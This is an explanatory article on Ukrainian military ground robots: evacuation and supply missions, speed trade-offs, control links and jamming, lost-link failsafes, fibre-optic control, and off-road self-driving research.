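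The operator can react in time only if somebody notices the threat. Russian crews also land drones beside roads and wait for a vehicle to pass, and such a drone may need only a few seconds to take off and strike. Its pilot can follow a robot that turns or brakes, so a correct steering decision may not be enough to save the robot. The robot's crew needs cover, a jammer, or a gun that a person or software can aim within seconds.

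The same vehicle can therefore allow minutes to correct one kind of failure and seconds to correct another. Slow speed helps with driving mistakes, but it also gives the enemy longer to find the robot. In Associated Press reporting relayed by UNIAN, a platoon commander acknowledged that some wounded soldiers refuse to ride on the robots. The Insider reports that supply robots near Pokrovsk survived two sorties on average. The Lowy Institute quotes an officer who said that in some conditions drones and rough terrain stop robots from arriving four times out of five.

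### What happens with a wounded soldier on board?

The First Separate Medical Battalion, part of Ukraine's Ground Forces, lost the use of a robot this way during a mission called "Fixic". An FPV drone had wounded a soldier, who could no longer walk. The crew planned a route of 29 kilometres each way and collected him in a robot with an armoured capsule. On the way back, the robot detected an enemy drone, and the crew accelerated as hard as they could. About four kilometres further on, an FPV drone hit the robot on the second attempt, according to Militarnyi's *UGV Armored Pod Rescued Wounded Soldier During Evacuation at Frontline*.

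The passenger had no warning. "There was no sound of the FPV," he said, in an account quoted by United24 Media. The crew's decision to accelerate was reasonable, but it couldn't prevent the hit. The capsule's armour, which worked without anyone's intervention, protected him from further injury, and soldiers from a neighbouring unit who happened to be close by pulled him out.

The figures from this mission also show that a robot may spend little of a journey at high speed. This one reached 38 km/h but averaged 18 km/h. At that average, 33 kilometres would have taken about one hour and 50 minutes. The mission lasted three hours and 25 minutes, so the robot probably stood still for about an hour and a half, unless the battalion measured the average differently.

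Rough ground can stop an evacuation as effectively as a drone. In the Kharkiv region, a robot named Gimli sank into mud in an open field with a wounded soldier on board. Its crew from the 58th Brigade sent a smaller robot, Ardal, to pull it free, and the operation took more than six hours, according to UA.News' *In the Kharkiv region, two ground robots helped evacuate a wounded soldier*. In this case, the crew had a second robot available, and no drone reached Gimli before Ardal did.

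In June 2026, the 110th Mechanised Brigade needed three robots to evacuate two wounded infantrymen, one of them in serious condition. A mine destroyed the first robot. The second reached the men but got caught on military obstacles on the way back. The crew then sent a third, which the men boarded, while a reconnaissance drone followed overhead. *Ground drones travel 56 km to evacuate two wounded Ukrainian soldiers* (Konyk, 2026) reports that the operation lasted 15 hours. The robots covered about 56 kilometres, so their average speed was under 4 km/h, including all delays.

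Other soldiers have waited weeks for rescue. One spent 33 days in a Russian-held settlement with a serious injury and a tourniquet before a robot from the First Separate Medical Battalion reached him. Six earlier attempts had failed, four by a neighbouring unit and two by the battalion, according to the battalion's count in Ukrinform's *AFU use robotic complex to evacuate wounded soldier from enemy-controlled territory*. Mines and drones waiting in ambush had stopped the battalion's two attempts, its spokesman told CBS News for *Robot rescues Ukrainian soldier trapped 33 days behind Russian lines*. On the seventh attempt, the robot hit an anti-personnel mine and drove 37 of its 64 kilometres on a damaged wheel. ArmyInform's *Rescuing a soldier on the 11th attempt* (2026) describes how the battalion brought out another soldier, from the 53rd Brigade, after ten failed attempts and the loss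 of two robots.

These cases suggest that an evacuation can be loosely coupled over several days but tightly coupled over a few minutes. If comrades can keep a wounded soldier alive under cover, the unit can try again after a failed attempt, though it loses time and perhaps a robot. Flying drones dropped food to the man who waited 33 days. Once a soldier is on the robot, there may be no time to help him if the robot breaks down in the open.

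Wounded soldiers can't always wait for repeated evacuation attempts. The company commander in the 92nd Brigade told CEPA that the average wait is a week and that some have died while waiting, despite receiving fluids and pain relief. The officer cited by the Lowy Institute said that four attempts in five fail in the worst conditions. At that rate, a unit needs five attempts on average for one success, and a patient with severe bleeding can't wait for that many. Successful rescues attract more publicity than deaths, so the published cases probably make repeated attempts look more effective than they are.

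### What would faster robots gain and lose?

Crews want faster robots because speed gives drones less time to find them. Andriy Dovbenko, who heads a Ukrainian technology network, told Pultarova that a ground robot should do at least 20 km/h. Makers already offer faster ones. TechUkraine's *The Heavyweights of the Last Mile* (2026) describes a new supply robot that can carry 700 kilograms at up to 50 km/h, and CBS News gives a top speed of 70 km/h for the MAUL, the evacuation robot in the 33-day rescue.

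The table shows both sides of the trade-off, using the same delay, reaction time and braking as the example above. In the last column, an FPV drone starts 500 metres behind the robot and flies at 100 km/h while the robot drives directly away from it.

| Robot's speed | Time to cross 20 km | Distance before braking | Total stopping distance | Time until the drone catches it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
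| 10 km/h | 2 hours | 4 m | 5.5 m | 20 seconds |
| 20 km/h | 1 hour | 8 m | 13 m | 22.5 seconds |
| 50 km/h | 24 minutes | 21 m | 53 m | 36 seconds |

Speed hardly helps a robot escape a drone that is already chasing it, since going from 10 to 20 km/h gains only two and a half seconds. It helps more before the chase, because the robot spends half as long in the zone. If supply robots near Pokrovsk had a 50% chance of surviving each sortie, they would last two sorties on average. If the danger were also the same in every minute of the journey, halving the journey time would raise the chance of survival to about 71% and the average life to between three and four sorties. The real gain would be smaller, since a robot passes the same number of mines at any speed.

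A faster robot needs a much longer distance to stop and is more likely to tip over. Doubling its speed quadruples the sideways force on it in a turn of the same radius. A bump that a slow robot can climb may throw a fast one off course, particularly if its wheels are rigid. At 50 km/h, the operator would have to recognise a crater from more than 50 metres away to stop in time. A wounded passenger may also not tolerate the ride at that speed.

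Crews can reduce this disadvantage by driving fast over open, even stretches where drones are the main danger and slowing down where there are ruts and debris. A higher top speed lets them do this, but it does not make the whole journey proportionately faster. In the 33-day rescue, the MAUL took just under six hours to cover 64 kilometres, an average of about 11 km/h. That is less than a sixth of its top speed, although the damaged wheel must explain part of the difference.

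On some journeys, lost connections delay a robot so much that a faster motor would make almost no difference. The commander in the 92nd Brigade once helped another unit guide a robot carrying a casualty along 1.7 kilometres of road, entirely within the kill zone. The trip took two and a half hours because, he said, the Starlink connection dropped every five metres. The robot averaged about 26 seconds per five metres, which would take less than two seconds at 10 km/h. The rest of the time, it stood on the road with the wounded man on board until the link returned. The commander thought it had survived by luck, and that 95 out of 100 such missions would fail.

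## Where is the operator, and what happens when the link is jammed?

The operators of Ukrainian ground robots work about 4 to 50 kilometres away, so only some are near enough to help a robot that has stopped. One machine-gun robot held a stretch of the front for 45 days. Its operators, who were among the closest, steered it by radio from a shelter four kilometres behind the line, Washington Monthly (2026) reports. Soldiers of the 20th Brigade run supply missions from a basement near Kostiantynivka, less than ten kilometres from the front.

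Other crews are much further back. *Russia and Ukraine wage high-tech war in the 'death zone'* (Indyukhova, 2026) follows a supply run on the Kupiansk front in which the driver sat 40 kilometres from the robot. In The Independent's *Ukraine's land robots are revolutionising the shapeshifting war with Russia*, Oleg Fedoryshyn, head of research and design at the robot maker DevDroid, describes controlling an area from a safe zone 50 kilometres from the robot. He has a commercial interest, but his figure is close to the distance Indyukhova reported. The commander she met, call sign "Scrooge", thought his crews could have run that night's missions from anywhere in the world.

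Distance alone barely slows an operator's reaction. A radio signal travels 50 kilometres in less than a fifth of a millisecond, and nearly all the delay comes from relays, internet routing and video compression. A distant post can even add slack because, as Fedoryshyn points out, a colleague can take over during a 24-hour watch. Handing over is harder in a shelter that nobody can safely enter or leave.

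An operator 40 kilometres away can't walk out to free a stuck wheel and must rely on people who are closer. In the Khartiia Brigade, a sergeant takes the robot to its launch site by pickup and calls an operator dozens of kilometres away, who drives it off the trailer, according to Frontliner's *Robotic warfare*. In the 92nd Assault Brigade, a driver delivers robots by van and carries a shotgun against drones. His company commander, Eugene, says in CEPA's *Mechanical Medics Transform Ukraine’s Frontline* that the unit never sends people within five kilometres of the front if a robot can do the job. At the far end of the route, soldiers come out of a dugout to unload the robot. So there are people near the robot at both ends, but perhaps nobody in between, where most of the driving takes place.

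Russian operators have reportedly had to move closer to their robots. According to Euromaidan Press' *Russia's ground drones lost Starlink*, they steer from handheld infantry consoles now that they have no satellite link.

### The driver, the drone pilot and the navigator

One person rarely runs a mission alone. In the basement near Kostiantynivka, one soldier drives the robot with a joystick while another, call sign "Akim", flies a drone above it. The robot has no camera, so the driver sees only the drone's video, the Associated Press reports in an article carried by Newsday. Akim also flies the drone along the route beforehand to look for mines and obstacles. On one mission, the pair sent the robot forward with 200 kilograms of supplies at about 6 km/h and brought it back.

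The 92nd Brigade's crew has a driver and a co-pilot who navigates. At night they steer by trees, towers and roads. On the Kupiansk front, the pilot of the escorting drone worked from a different command post from the driver, about 20 kilometres from the robot. Teams spread over several rooms or posts need a way to talk. Reuters' *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'* reports that the operators of NC13, an assault robot unit in the Third Army Corps, use the messaging platform Discord.

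An overhead drone gives the crew a wider view than a camera half a metre above the ground, and a second source of video if the robot has its own camera. But when the drone provides the only picture, supervision requires both the drone's video link and the robot's command link, as well as a way for the pilot and the driver to talk if they sit in different places. If the video fails, the driver can still stop the robot but can't see where it is going. If the command link fails, nobody can stop the robot, even if the pilot can see it heading for a ditch.

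Even when everything works, the crew may be unable to save the robot. Indyukhova watched the Kupiansk crew halt their robot, nicknamed "Dream", halfway to its destination because a Russian drone was near. About an hour later the robot came under attack, and the crew watched on their screens as its cargo caught fire. Scrooge expected his mechanics to repair the robot.

### Five kinds of link

Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist known as "Flash" who advises Ukraine's defence minister, calls communication the most important and most difficult issue with ground robots. He considers the vehicles fairly simple, Euromaidan Press' *Problem with Ukraine’s 25,000 combat robots isn’t hardware* reports. The Modern War Institute lists satellite, line-of-sight radio, fibre-optic cable and airborne relays among the links in use, and some units also use the mobile phone network.

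Direct radio is the simplest of these. The operator's antenna transmits straight to the robot, with no network in between to add delay. Its weakness is its short range. In *SpaceX Starlink internet isn't fast enough for Ukraine's combat robots*, a Ukrainian developer named Burukin puts it at only a couple of kilometres when both antennas are near the ground. Friendly equipment can also disrupt the link. Soldiers told Euromaidan Press that the radio controls of some foreign-made robots stopped working when a Ukrainian drone flew nearby.

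In a mesh network, each radio modem also passes on other modems' signals, so a message can reach the robot in several hops and take another path if one modem fails. The 92nd Brigade's mesh has a range of about seven kilometres, or about 30 with a small aircraft carrying a transmitter. The brigade also sends a separate robot forward as a relay. Each hop adds some delay and uses some of the network's capacity. Good modems are hard to obtain. Beskrestnov says in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine needs to build its own high-speed Mesh tech* that Western ones are too expensive and that Ukraine cannot rely on China the way Russia does.

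Some units connect robots through LTE, the fourth-generation mobile phone standard. Euromaidan Press' *From trenches to dugouts, Ukraine’s advanced UGVs execute missions* describes engineers converting drones to LTE or Starlink to get around Russian jamming. A phone network covers long distances without the unit needing its own relay, but only where a nearby tower still has power and a connection to the rest of the network. Testouri and colleagues' remotely driven car used a peacetime network, and a damaged network near the front would probably perform worse.

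Starlink is the Ukrainian army's standard link for driving robots at long range, although units usually have to fit the terminals themselves. Because the signal comes from above, hills between the driver and the robot matter little. The satellites fly about 550 kilometres up, so the signal takes only about four milliseconds to travel up and down, and most of the delay arises elsewhere. But a terminal on a robot may get as little as 10 megabits per second, which gives poor video. Burukin adds that vibration on rough ground makes the terminals malfunction and that cloud, rain and tree cover weaken the signal.

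The last kind of link is a fibre-optic cable, a thin glass thread that carries video and commands as light and unwinds from a spool as the robot drives.

| Link | Reported range | Delay | Exposure to jamming | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct radio | About 2 km near the ground, over 40 km with a relay drone | Low | High | A building, bank or ditch blocks the signal |
| Mesh radio | About 7 km, or 30 km with a relay aircraft | Grows with each hop | High, but signals can take another path | A relay goes down or drops out of sight |
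| Mobile phone network | Wherever a tower gives coverage | 0.2 s for video in a peacetime test | Moderate to high | The tower loses power or its connection |
| Starlink | Almost unlimited under open sky | Low with a good signal | Lower than radio, but no longer negligible | Trees, vibration or a lost satellite position |
| Fibre-optic cable | Over 20 km | Very low | None | The cable snags or breaks |

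Crews often combine several of these. The 92nd Brigade's supply robot has 16 connection points and automatically switches to whichever gives the best link. In Perrow's terms, the connection points are substitutes for one another, and they loosen the coupling between one lost signal and the robot's movement. They help less if one cause can disable several at once. A deep ditch can block all the ground radios, and a flat battery cuts off all 16 connection points.

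### Why the signal is worse near the ground

Radio waves at the frequencies that carry video travel in nearly straight lines, so anything solid between two antennas weakens or blocks them. A flying drone can rise above most obstacles, but a ground robot's antenna is perhaps a metre high, and a railway embankment or a ruined house is enough to block its signal. In Afghanistan, Jorge Rivero's bomb-disposal team most often failed because its robot lost the link behind buildings or in ditches. The team leader then had to walk up and disarm the bomb by hand.

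The curve of the Earth limits the range even on perfectly smooth ground. For two antennas at heights *h*₁ and *h*₂ in metres, the greatest distance is roughly

range in km = 4.1 × (√*h*₁ + √*h*₂).

Two antennas one metre high can reach each other over at most about 8 kilometres. Raising one of them to 10 metres on a mast extends the limit to about 17 kilometres, and raising it to 150 metres on a drone extends it to about 54. Hills, trees and ruins at the front make real ranges shorter, but the increase fits Burukin's experience. His team's relay drones, tethered at a height of 150 metres, raise the range from a couple of kilometres to more than 40.

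Reflections from the ground cause a further loss. One wave travels directly to the receiver, while another bounces off the ground and arrives almost at the same moment but with its peaks and troughs reversed, so the two partly cancel. Over long, flat stretches the received power is proportional to

(*h*₁ × *h*₂)² ÷ distance⁴.

Doubling the distance then cuts the received power to a sixteenth, compared with a quarter in open air. Raising one antenna from one metre to ten gives a hundred times as much power at the same distance, or about three times the range.

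Crews can gain height with a mast, a relay drone or a position on a hill. A Ukrainian ground robot called Plushch ("ivy") carries a retractable 10-metre mast for relaying signals. Euromaidan Press reports that the mast goes up in 80 seconds and the operator can be up to ten kilometres away. *UAV-Mounted Aerial Relays in Military Communications* (Al-Kamali, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research, also finds an advantage in height, because a relay in the air can pass signals over obstacles that would block one on the ground, and can move as the battle changes. But a high relay is in view of more enemy jammers and drones, and if it is lost, the robot may be too far away for any other radio.

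Al-Kamali and colleagues cite a US Department of Defense standard that specifies a delay below 100 milliseconds and a link that works 99.99% of the time, which is all but about a third of a second per hour. The robot that kept losing Starlink while carrying a casualty had a working link for only about 7% of its journey, assuming it drove at 10 km/h whenever it could.

Trees alone can disrupt the link to a ground robot. During NATO's Exercise Crystal Arrow in south-eastern Latvia, from 5 to 15 May 2026, the first brigade-level trial of ground robots, operators reported that dense woodland repeatedly interfered with both control and data, according to Developments Today. Its account draws on a visit described in Breaking Defense's *Ground robots in Latvia and the history of manned-unmanned teaming* (2026). A Latvian soldier who operated a robot called Natrix said the canopy can quickly weaken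 or block the Starlink signal. Natrix therefore also carries a long-range radio and a short-range one. Canadian soldiers had similar trouble with a small flying drone near the tree line.

C4ISRNET's *Near Russian border, NATO grapples with ground robots in combat* (2026) reports that forests cover about half of Latvia and that suppliers, including Ukraine's UGV Laboratory, used the exercise to learn how the Baltic forest differs from Ukraine. Radio carries better over Ukraine's open fields, but they offer robots less cover from drones. A robot is most likely to lose its link in the belts of trees between the fields, where a crew would want to hide it. Eugene's team cannot reach some wooded positions, so troops carry the supplies the last stretch by hand.

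### What jamming does to one robot

A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies that a receiver is listening to. Whether the receiver can still pick out the real signal depends on how strong the two are when they arrive. In open air, with similar antennas,

jamming ÷ signal = (jammer's power ÷ operator's power) × (distance to operator ÷ distance to jammer)².

Suppose the operator's transmitter and the jammer are equally powerful, and the robot is ten kilometres from the operator's antenna and two kilometres from the jammer. The jammer's noise would reach the robot 25 times stronger than the operator's commands. If a relay drone two kilometres from the robot retransmitted the commands at the same power, they would arrive as strong as the noise. Relays therefore help against jamming as well as terrain. A robot also becomes easier to jam as it drives towards the enemy.

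Commands and video can fail separately. The robot receives commands close to the enemy, while the operator's antenna receives video further back. A Russian jammer may therefore cut the commands while the operator still sees a clear picture of a robot that no longer responds. But video needs megabits per second and commands only a tiny fraction of that, so moderate interference may blur or freeze the picture while the commands still get through. An operator who notices the frozen picture can then stop the robot. If the commands fail, the operator can do nothing until the link returns, unless the robot has a second link.

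Satellite positioning is easier still to jam, because signals from GPS satellites some 20,000 kilometres away are extremely faint when they reach the ground. Eugene says GPS often drops out under Russian jamming, and his operators then navigate by video from a nearby Mavic quadcopter. This is possible because the robot moves slowly enough for the navigator to compare a crossroads with the map before the robot reaches it.

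A Starlink terminal also uses GPS to find its position and connect to the satellites, so heavy GPS jamming can cut the link completely, according to Eugene. The same jamming may then make the robot lose its position and its connection to the driver at once, so satellite positioning and satellite communication are not independent safeguards.

Russia has also jammed Starlink directly. In 2026 Beskrestnov wrote on Facebook that Ukrainian forces were again detecting a Russian system called Volna Kupol Garant, which beams powerful interference at the satellites from the ground. The Odessa Journal article *Serhiy 'Flash' Beskrestnov* reports that Ukraine recorded the first case near Kharkiv in 2023, destroyed the equipment, and saw no repeated large-scale use until 2026. The system fills six trailers and transmits between 14 and 14.5 gigahertz. Starlink terminals use that band to send data up to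 the satellite, so the jamming probably threatens the robot's outgoing video more than the commands it receives.

According to Beskrestnov, one system can affect up to 20 square kilometres. A circle of that area would be about five kilometres across, and a robot at 10 km/h would need half an hour to drive through it. That is a serious gap on one route, but the area is a very small part of a front more than 1,000 kilometres long. Beskrestnov gives no count of the robots affected. He says the jamming resumed after Ukraine began medium-range strikes on Russian supply lines, so its main purpose may be to protect those lines rather than to stop ground robots. A network-wide Starlink outage, by contrast, would cut off robots along the whole front at once.

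The Modern War Institute reports that Ukrainian brigade workshops switch frequencies and reprogram radios as new jammers appear. The 92nd Brigade takes about a week to prepare a factory-made robot for the front. Brigades have a good deal of time to adapt between missions, but a robot that loses its signal halfway along a road can use only the fallback options its crew fitted before it left.

### What does a robot do without a link?

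Beskrestnov says that a robot drops out of the mission when it loses the control channel. It either stops or enters an "uncontrolled state", and in both cases it becomes vulnerable. Even a brief loss, he says, can put it out of action regardless of its technical condition or weapons. He does not explain what the uncontrolled state involves, but the motors may keep following the last command they received.

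To keep a robot from driving on after the link drops, engineers commonly use a timer that cuts the motors if no new command arrives within a set period. At 10 km/h, a robot travels about 1.4 metres before a half-second timer cuts the motors, and more than 8 metres with a three-second timer. A short timer is safer near a ditch, but it also stops the robot at every brief loss of signal. Where the link drops every few metres, a crew trying to get the robot to cover may prefer the longer setting.

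When the timer runs out, the robot can stay where it is until its crew intervenes, wait for a fixed time and then do something else, retrace its path, or continue to its destination. The best choice depends on what the robot is carrying.

Stopping does a supply robot little harm if it happens under trees. TechUkraine's *Lanka Robotics* describes robots frequently lost in tree lines and urban ruins after connection failures, though it is a weak source because it is a funding appeal for a start-up that wants to sell a remedy. Its description fits Beskrestnov's account and suggests that some losses crews blame on FPV drones began with a lost link.

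Retracing looks attractive for supply runs because the robot had a signal a few metres earlier. It would not need GPS, because it could measure its path by counting wheel turns. A 5% error would put it off by one metre after 20 metres of reversing, but by 250 metres after five kilometres, so a short retreat to the last place with a signal is much more practical than an unguided drive home. None of the crews interviewed by CEPA, Frontliner and Newsday mentions a robot that backs up by itself. Lanka Robotics hopes to offer robots that continue without an operator, which requires them to steer themselves around obstacles.

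The best-documented cases of robots stopping and waiting when they lose their link involve two evacuation robots, the one in the Starlink road casualty case and the Zmiy near Pokrovsk. Both drove on once their links returned.

Retracing carries an extra danger during an evacuation because, once the robot has collected the soldier and turned for home, the path behind it leads back to the front. Backing up a few metres may restore the signal, but a longer retreat would take the patient away from the ambulance. If the road were clear, continuing would shorten the patient's time in the open. But without a signal, the operator could not steer around a fresh crater or slow down if the patient was in pain. A crew could choose different settings for the outward and return journeys if the robot's software allowed it.

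An armed robot needs one lost-link setting for its wheels and another for its gun. If both stop, the robot doesn't fire unsupervised, but any infantry who rely on it lose their cover without warning. If it was holding a position alone, the position is undefended until the link returns. There is little published evidence on armed robots. Beskrestnov's remark covers them, but he does not describe what happens to the weapon when the link is lost.

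No lost-link setting is wholly safe for a robot that carries explosives. NC13's four-wheeled "Hyenas" carry explosives to Russian dugouts, and one of the unit's mechanics told Reuters of a 20-kilogram charge. If such a robot stops when it loses its link, it leaves a live charge on the ground, perhaps where Russian soldiers can recover it. If it retraces its path, it brings the charge back towards the people who sent it. If it continues, it may reach a place that has changed since the operator last saw it, for example because soldiers have come out to surrender. The robot's low speed gives people nearby some time to get away, but only if they know that nobody is steering it.

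### Can a cable keep a person in control?

Radio jammers cannot disrupt a control link that runs through fibre-optic cable, and buildings and ditches do not block it. Light takes about a tenth of a millisecond to travel through 20 kilometres of fibre. The operator gets a sharp picture with very little delay, and the robot need not transmit radio signals that Russian direction-finders could locate. While the cable works, an army does not need to let the robot run unsupervised in case the radio fails.

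Cable control predates the war in Ukraine. The German Goliath had an electrical cable, and Burgett and McMinn describe US Army tests of expendable fibre-optic cable on several ground vehicles. In the spring of 2025, Brave1 tested seven Ukrainian fibre-optic models. Ukraine had not yet fielded any, and Brave1 said the technology was not ready for mass use (Altman, 2025, *Unmanned Ground Vehicles Controlled Via Fiber Optic Cables Being Tested By Ukraine*). At least some units have since begun using it. The 92nd Brigade uses fibre where the terrain suits it, and United24 Media's *Ukrainian Ground Drones Use Fiber Optics to Bypass Russian Jamming* gives a range of more than 20 kilometres.

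The cable's weight is less of a problem for ground robots than for aerial drones. Ten kilometres of cable weigh about 2.1 kilograms, so 20 kilometres take up about 2% of a 200-kilogram load. A small FPV drone may have to carry a smaller warhead to offset the cable's weight.

A ground robot's cable is at much greater risk than a flying drone's. The drone drops its cable from above, while the robot lays it among stones, branches and wire, where other vehicles can drive over it. Euromaidan Press' *TWZ* (2025), a summary of Altman's article, says that the robots in Brave1's test stalled when their cables caught on debris and plants. Altman himself only names tangling as a problem that developers still have to overcome, and says it is unclear how the tests dealt with it.

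Fibre-optic control is harder to use on return journeys than on one-way trips. Brave1 told Altman that fibre was less suitable for logistics because robots that go out and back along the same route can catch one another's cables. It said it planned to use fibre for explosive robots and high-risk combat instead. A robot may also drive over its own cable when it turns round. The developer Dronarium has shown a fibre-controlled robot manoeuvring over rough terrain and reversing, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Ground Drones Gain Jamming-Resistant Fiber-Optic Control*. But a demonstration is a much easier test than nightly use on a muddy road shared by a dozen robots.

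A broken cable also fails all at once, whereas a weakening radio signal often gives the operator some warning. One remedy is to add a radio. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Develops Bambetel Ground Drone With Simultaneous Fiber-Optic and Radio Control* describes a ground robot with a fibre-optic link and a backup radio channel. This is better redundancy than two radios because jamming doesn't affect the cable, and a sharp stone that cuts the cable leaves the radio working. If the cable broke on one trip in ten and the radio failed independently on one in five, the operator would lose both on only one trip in fifty. The real figure would be higher because shellfire and jamming are both heaviest where the fighting is.

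Fibre therefore suits an armed robot that drives out once and holds a position, or an explosive one that never comes back. These robots could do the most harm if their operators lost control of them. Supply and evacuation robots make most of the trips, but they have to return, often along a road that other robots are using. Unless developers find a cable that survives such traffic, most missions will still depend on radio and satellite links that trees can block and Russia can jam.

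## How far can ground robots drive themselves?

Self-driving software lets a ground robot keep moving when it loses contact with its operator, but usually not for long. Robots from the Ukrainian maker DevDroid cross only short stretches without a signal before the operator takes over again, according to Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers*. DevDroid's Oleh Fedoryshyn points out that Tesla took ten years to make its car autopilot work, and frontline dirt roads are cratered and unmarked. Remote steering is still the dominant way to control vehicles on rough ground, as Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *PATH*, a study of software that advises remote drivers.

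Even short stretches of self-driving could make a large difference. One robot took two and a half hours to carry a casualty 1.7 kilometres because its Starlink connection kept dropping. If it could have steered itself whenever the connection dropped, the trip would have taken about ten minutes at 10 km/h. Longer journeys are much harder. The software has to work out where the robot is, which ground it can cross, which path to take and when it needs help.

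### Finding a position without satellites

Most self-driving vehicles combine inertial sensors with satellite positioning, as Versano and Klein (2026) explain in *A Hybrid Neural-Assisted Unscented Kalman Filter for Unmanned Ground Vehicle Navigation*. The inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation many times a second, and software adds up the measurements to estimate how far the vehicle has moved and in which direction. Each satellite fix then corrects the estimate. Versano and Klein trained a neural network to judge how noisy both kinds of measurement were at any moment. In 160 minutes of recordings from three vehicles, their method's position estimates were 12.7% more accurate than those of an existing adaptive method. The method still needs satellite fixes, which Russian jamming often blocks.

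Without those fixes, small errors grow quickly. If an accelerometer is wrong by a constant amount,

position error = ½ × sensor error × time².

A constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared in measured acceleration, about a thousandth of gravity, puts a robot's estimate of its position off by 18 metres after one minute and by 1.8 kilometres after ten. A robot whose satellite navigation is jammed therefore needs to correct its estimate by comparing its surroundings with a reference, such as a map.

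One solution is lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. *AlphaTruck* (Rana, Thorpe and colleagues, 2026) describes a small truck that uses lidar to drive itself across country at 6 to 10 metres a second (22 to 36 km/h). Its software compares each laser scan with the one before, combines the difference with the inertial measurements, and updates the truck's position about 200 times a second. It does not count wheel turns, because wheels slip too much at high speed.

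This method tracks movement well over short distances, but small errors add up. AlphaTruck corrects them by matching its scans to an existing map, or by using precise satellite positioning where it has no map. Under heavy jamming it can use only the map, so someone must have scanned the route beforehand.

Aerial photographs could replace the scan. *BEV-Patch-PF* (Lee, Quattrociocchi and colleagues, 2025) describes software that starts with many guesses about where a vehicle is and which way it faces. For each guess, it cuts the matching patch out of an aerial photograph and compares it with an overhead view built from the vehicle's camera. It favours the guesses that fit and shifts them as the vehicle moves. Where the view is ambiguous, it gives the comparison less weight so that it does not commit too early to a wrong position. On routes not used in training, its error was 6.6 times lower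 than that of a method that looks up the most similar photograph.

Researchers have so far tested such methods mainly on roads. *GOOSELoc* (2026) introduced a set of off-road test data because earlier collections all concentrated on towns and roads. In Ukraine the photographs also have to be recent, because a road that has lost its trees and gained craters may no longer resemble last year's picture.

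### Judging which ground is passable

Stuart Young ran the off-road driving programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency. He told AFCEA, a US association for military communications, that off-road vehicles have to work out whether the ground ahead will support them, whereas self-driving cars usually follow roads whose surface is well known.

A self-driving ground robot usually divides its surroundings into small squares and gives each one a difficulty score, which is high for a ditch and low for a firm track. A simple rule can calculate the score from slope and roughness, but it often fails in vegetation because tall grass that the robot can drive through can have the same shape as a wall.

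*TravSUITE* (Triest, Shaban and colleagues, 2026) describes software that learned the costs from about four hours of expert driving, recorded in a full-size all-terrain vehicle through all four seasons. During training, the software planned its own path to a point the expert had reached 50 metres further on. It then lowered the cost of squares the expert had crossed and raised the cost of squares that only its own path had crossed. After many repetitions, its paths came to resemble the expert's.

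The software also estimates what lies behind bushes and over crests. The researchers trained it to predict, from the view at one moment, the fuller map that the vehicle built up as it drove on. In a road test without this training, the vehicle headed into vegetation just outside the camera's view and got stuck in a dead end.

A wrong estimate can be dangerous, so the software gives each square a range of possible penalties for driving over it. Suppose a square has an 80% chance of a penalty of 1 and a 20% chance of a penalty of 10. Its average penalty is 2.8, which may look acceptable, but the average of the worst fifth of outcomes is 10. Triest and colleagues had the vehicle plan its route using these worst-case averages, with more caution at higher speeds. It drove around a group of traffic cones, which had not appeared in its training data. When it used average penalties instead, it planned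 a path straight through them.

Each square on the map was 40 centimetres wide, so the map could easily miss a loose power line of the kind that tangles robots' tracks in abandoned villages. It would not show a buried mine at all, because these sensors only measure the surface.

### Choosing a path

Software can choose a path by simulating hundreds of them. AlphaTruck's planner generates 600 sequences of steering and throttle commands, predicts where each would take the truck over the next two seconds, and adds up the penalties for the squares the truck would cross. It combines the sequences into one, giving the most weight to those with the lowest totals, and carries out only the first moment of the result. It repeats this up to 50 times a second.

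A planner that looks only two seconds ahead covers less than six metres at 10 km/h, so it can avoid a rock and still drive into a dead end. *Distilling Global Traversability Priors for Image-based Affordance Prediction in Off-road Environments* (2026) addresses this problem. The researchers used satellite images to map which ground a vehicle could cross, planned long routes over the map, and trained a camera system to pick out directions that avoided dead ends. They tested it on an all-terrain vehicle over five courses totalling about 1.5 kilometres. A person had to intervene 16 times when the vehicle used only its short-range planner and twice when it had the new system. Total time fell from 504 to 326 seconds.

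Reliance on satellite images is a weakness here too. The test site's tree cover had changed since the images were taken, and some ground had eroded. The system still worked, but the researchers expect training to be less effective where the ground differs greatly from the images, as it often would after heavy shelling.

### Recognising when the robot needs help

A robot needs to call its operator sometimes to reduce the risk of driving into a ditch, but it saves no work if it calls about every bush it is unsure of. *When to Ask for Help* (Samineni, Thorpe and colleagues, 2026) bases the decision to ask on whether more information would change the robot's path. In that system the help comes from a small flying drone, but a robot could use the same test to decide when to alert a person.

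The planner generates 128 possible paths covering the next four seconds and gives the whole set a score:

score = average over all paths of (chance that the path is clear), counting a path as zero if it gets the robot almost nowhere.

If a path crosses three doubtful places, each with a 30% chance of being blocked, the chance that it is clear is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. When the score stays below 20% for two seconds, the software recalculates it twice, first assuming that the doubtful places are clear and then that they are blocked. The robot requests an aerial picture of the area only if one of these assumptions would raise the score enough, because otherwise a picture is unlikely to help.

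The drone photographs the area, and software estimates the height of the vegetation and marks anything taller than half a metre as an obstacle. The robot adds this to its own map and replans its route. This requires a working radio link between robot and drone. Even in field tests with no enemy, network faults lost two of eight requests.

### The Lava regiment's supply run

On 28 October 2026, the 21st Unmanned Systems Regiment "Lava", part of the Ukrainian National Guard's Khartiia Corps, announced that a ground robot on a supply mission in the Kharkiv sector had driven 93% of a 20-kilometre route without operator control. A person drove the remaining 1.4 kilometres. The regiment called the mission the first of its kind in combat.

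*93% of route without operator*, Censor.NET's report of the announcement, describes how a separate robot first drove the route and scanned it with lidar. Software turned the scan into a three-dimensional model, which the supply robot then followed. The supply robot used cameras to detect the road, roadsides and obstacles along the way, and AI software steered it. The operator could adjust the route and set the speed for particular sections. The company Apex AI is developing the software, and the regiment helped set the technical requirements and test it in the field.

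Cost may be part of the reason the lidar is on a separate robot. AlphaTruck's lidar costs about $1,000, and the whole vehicle costs about $9,000, close to the price of a typical Ukrainian supply robot. If one mapping robot can serve many supply robots that carry only cameras, the unit loses less money when an FPV drone destroys a supply robot.

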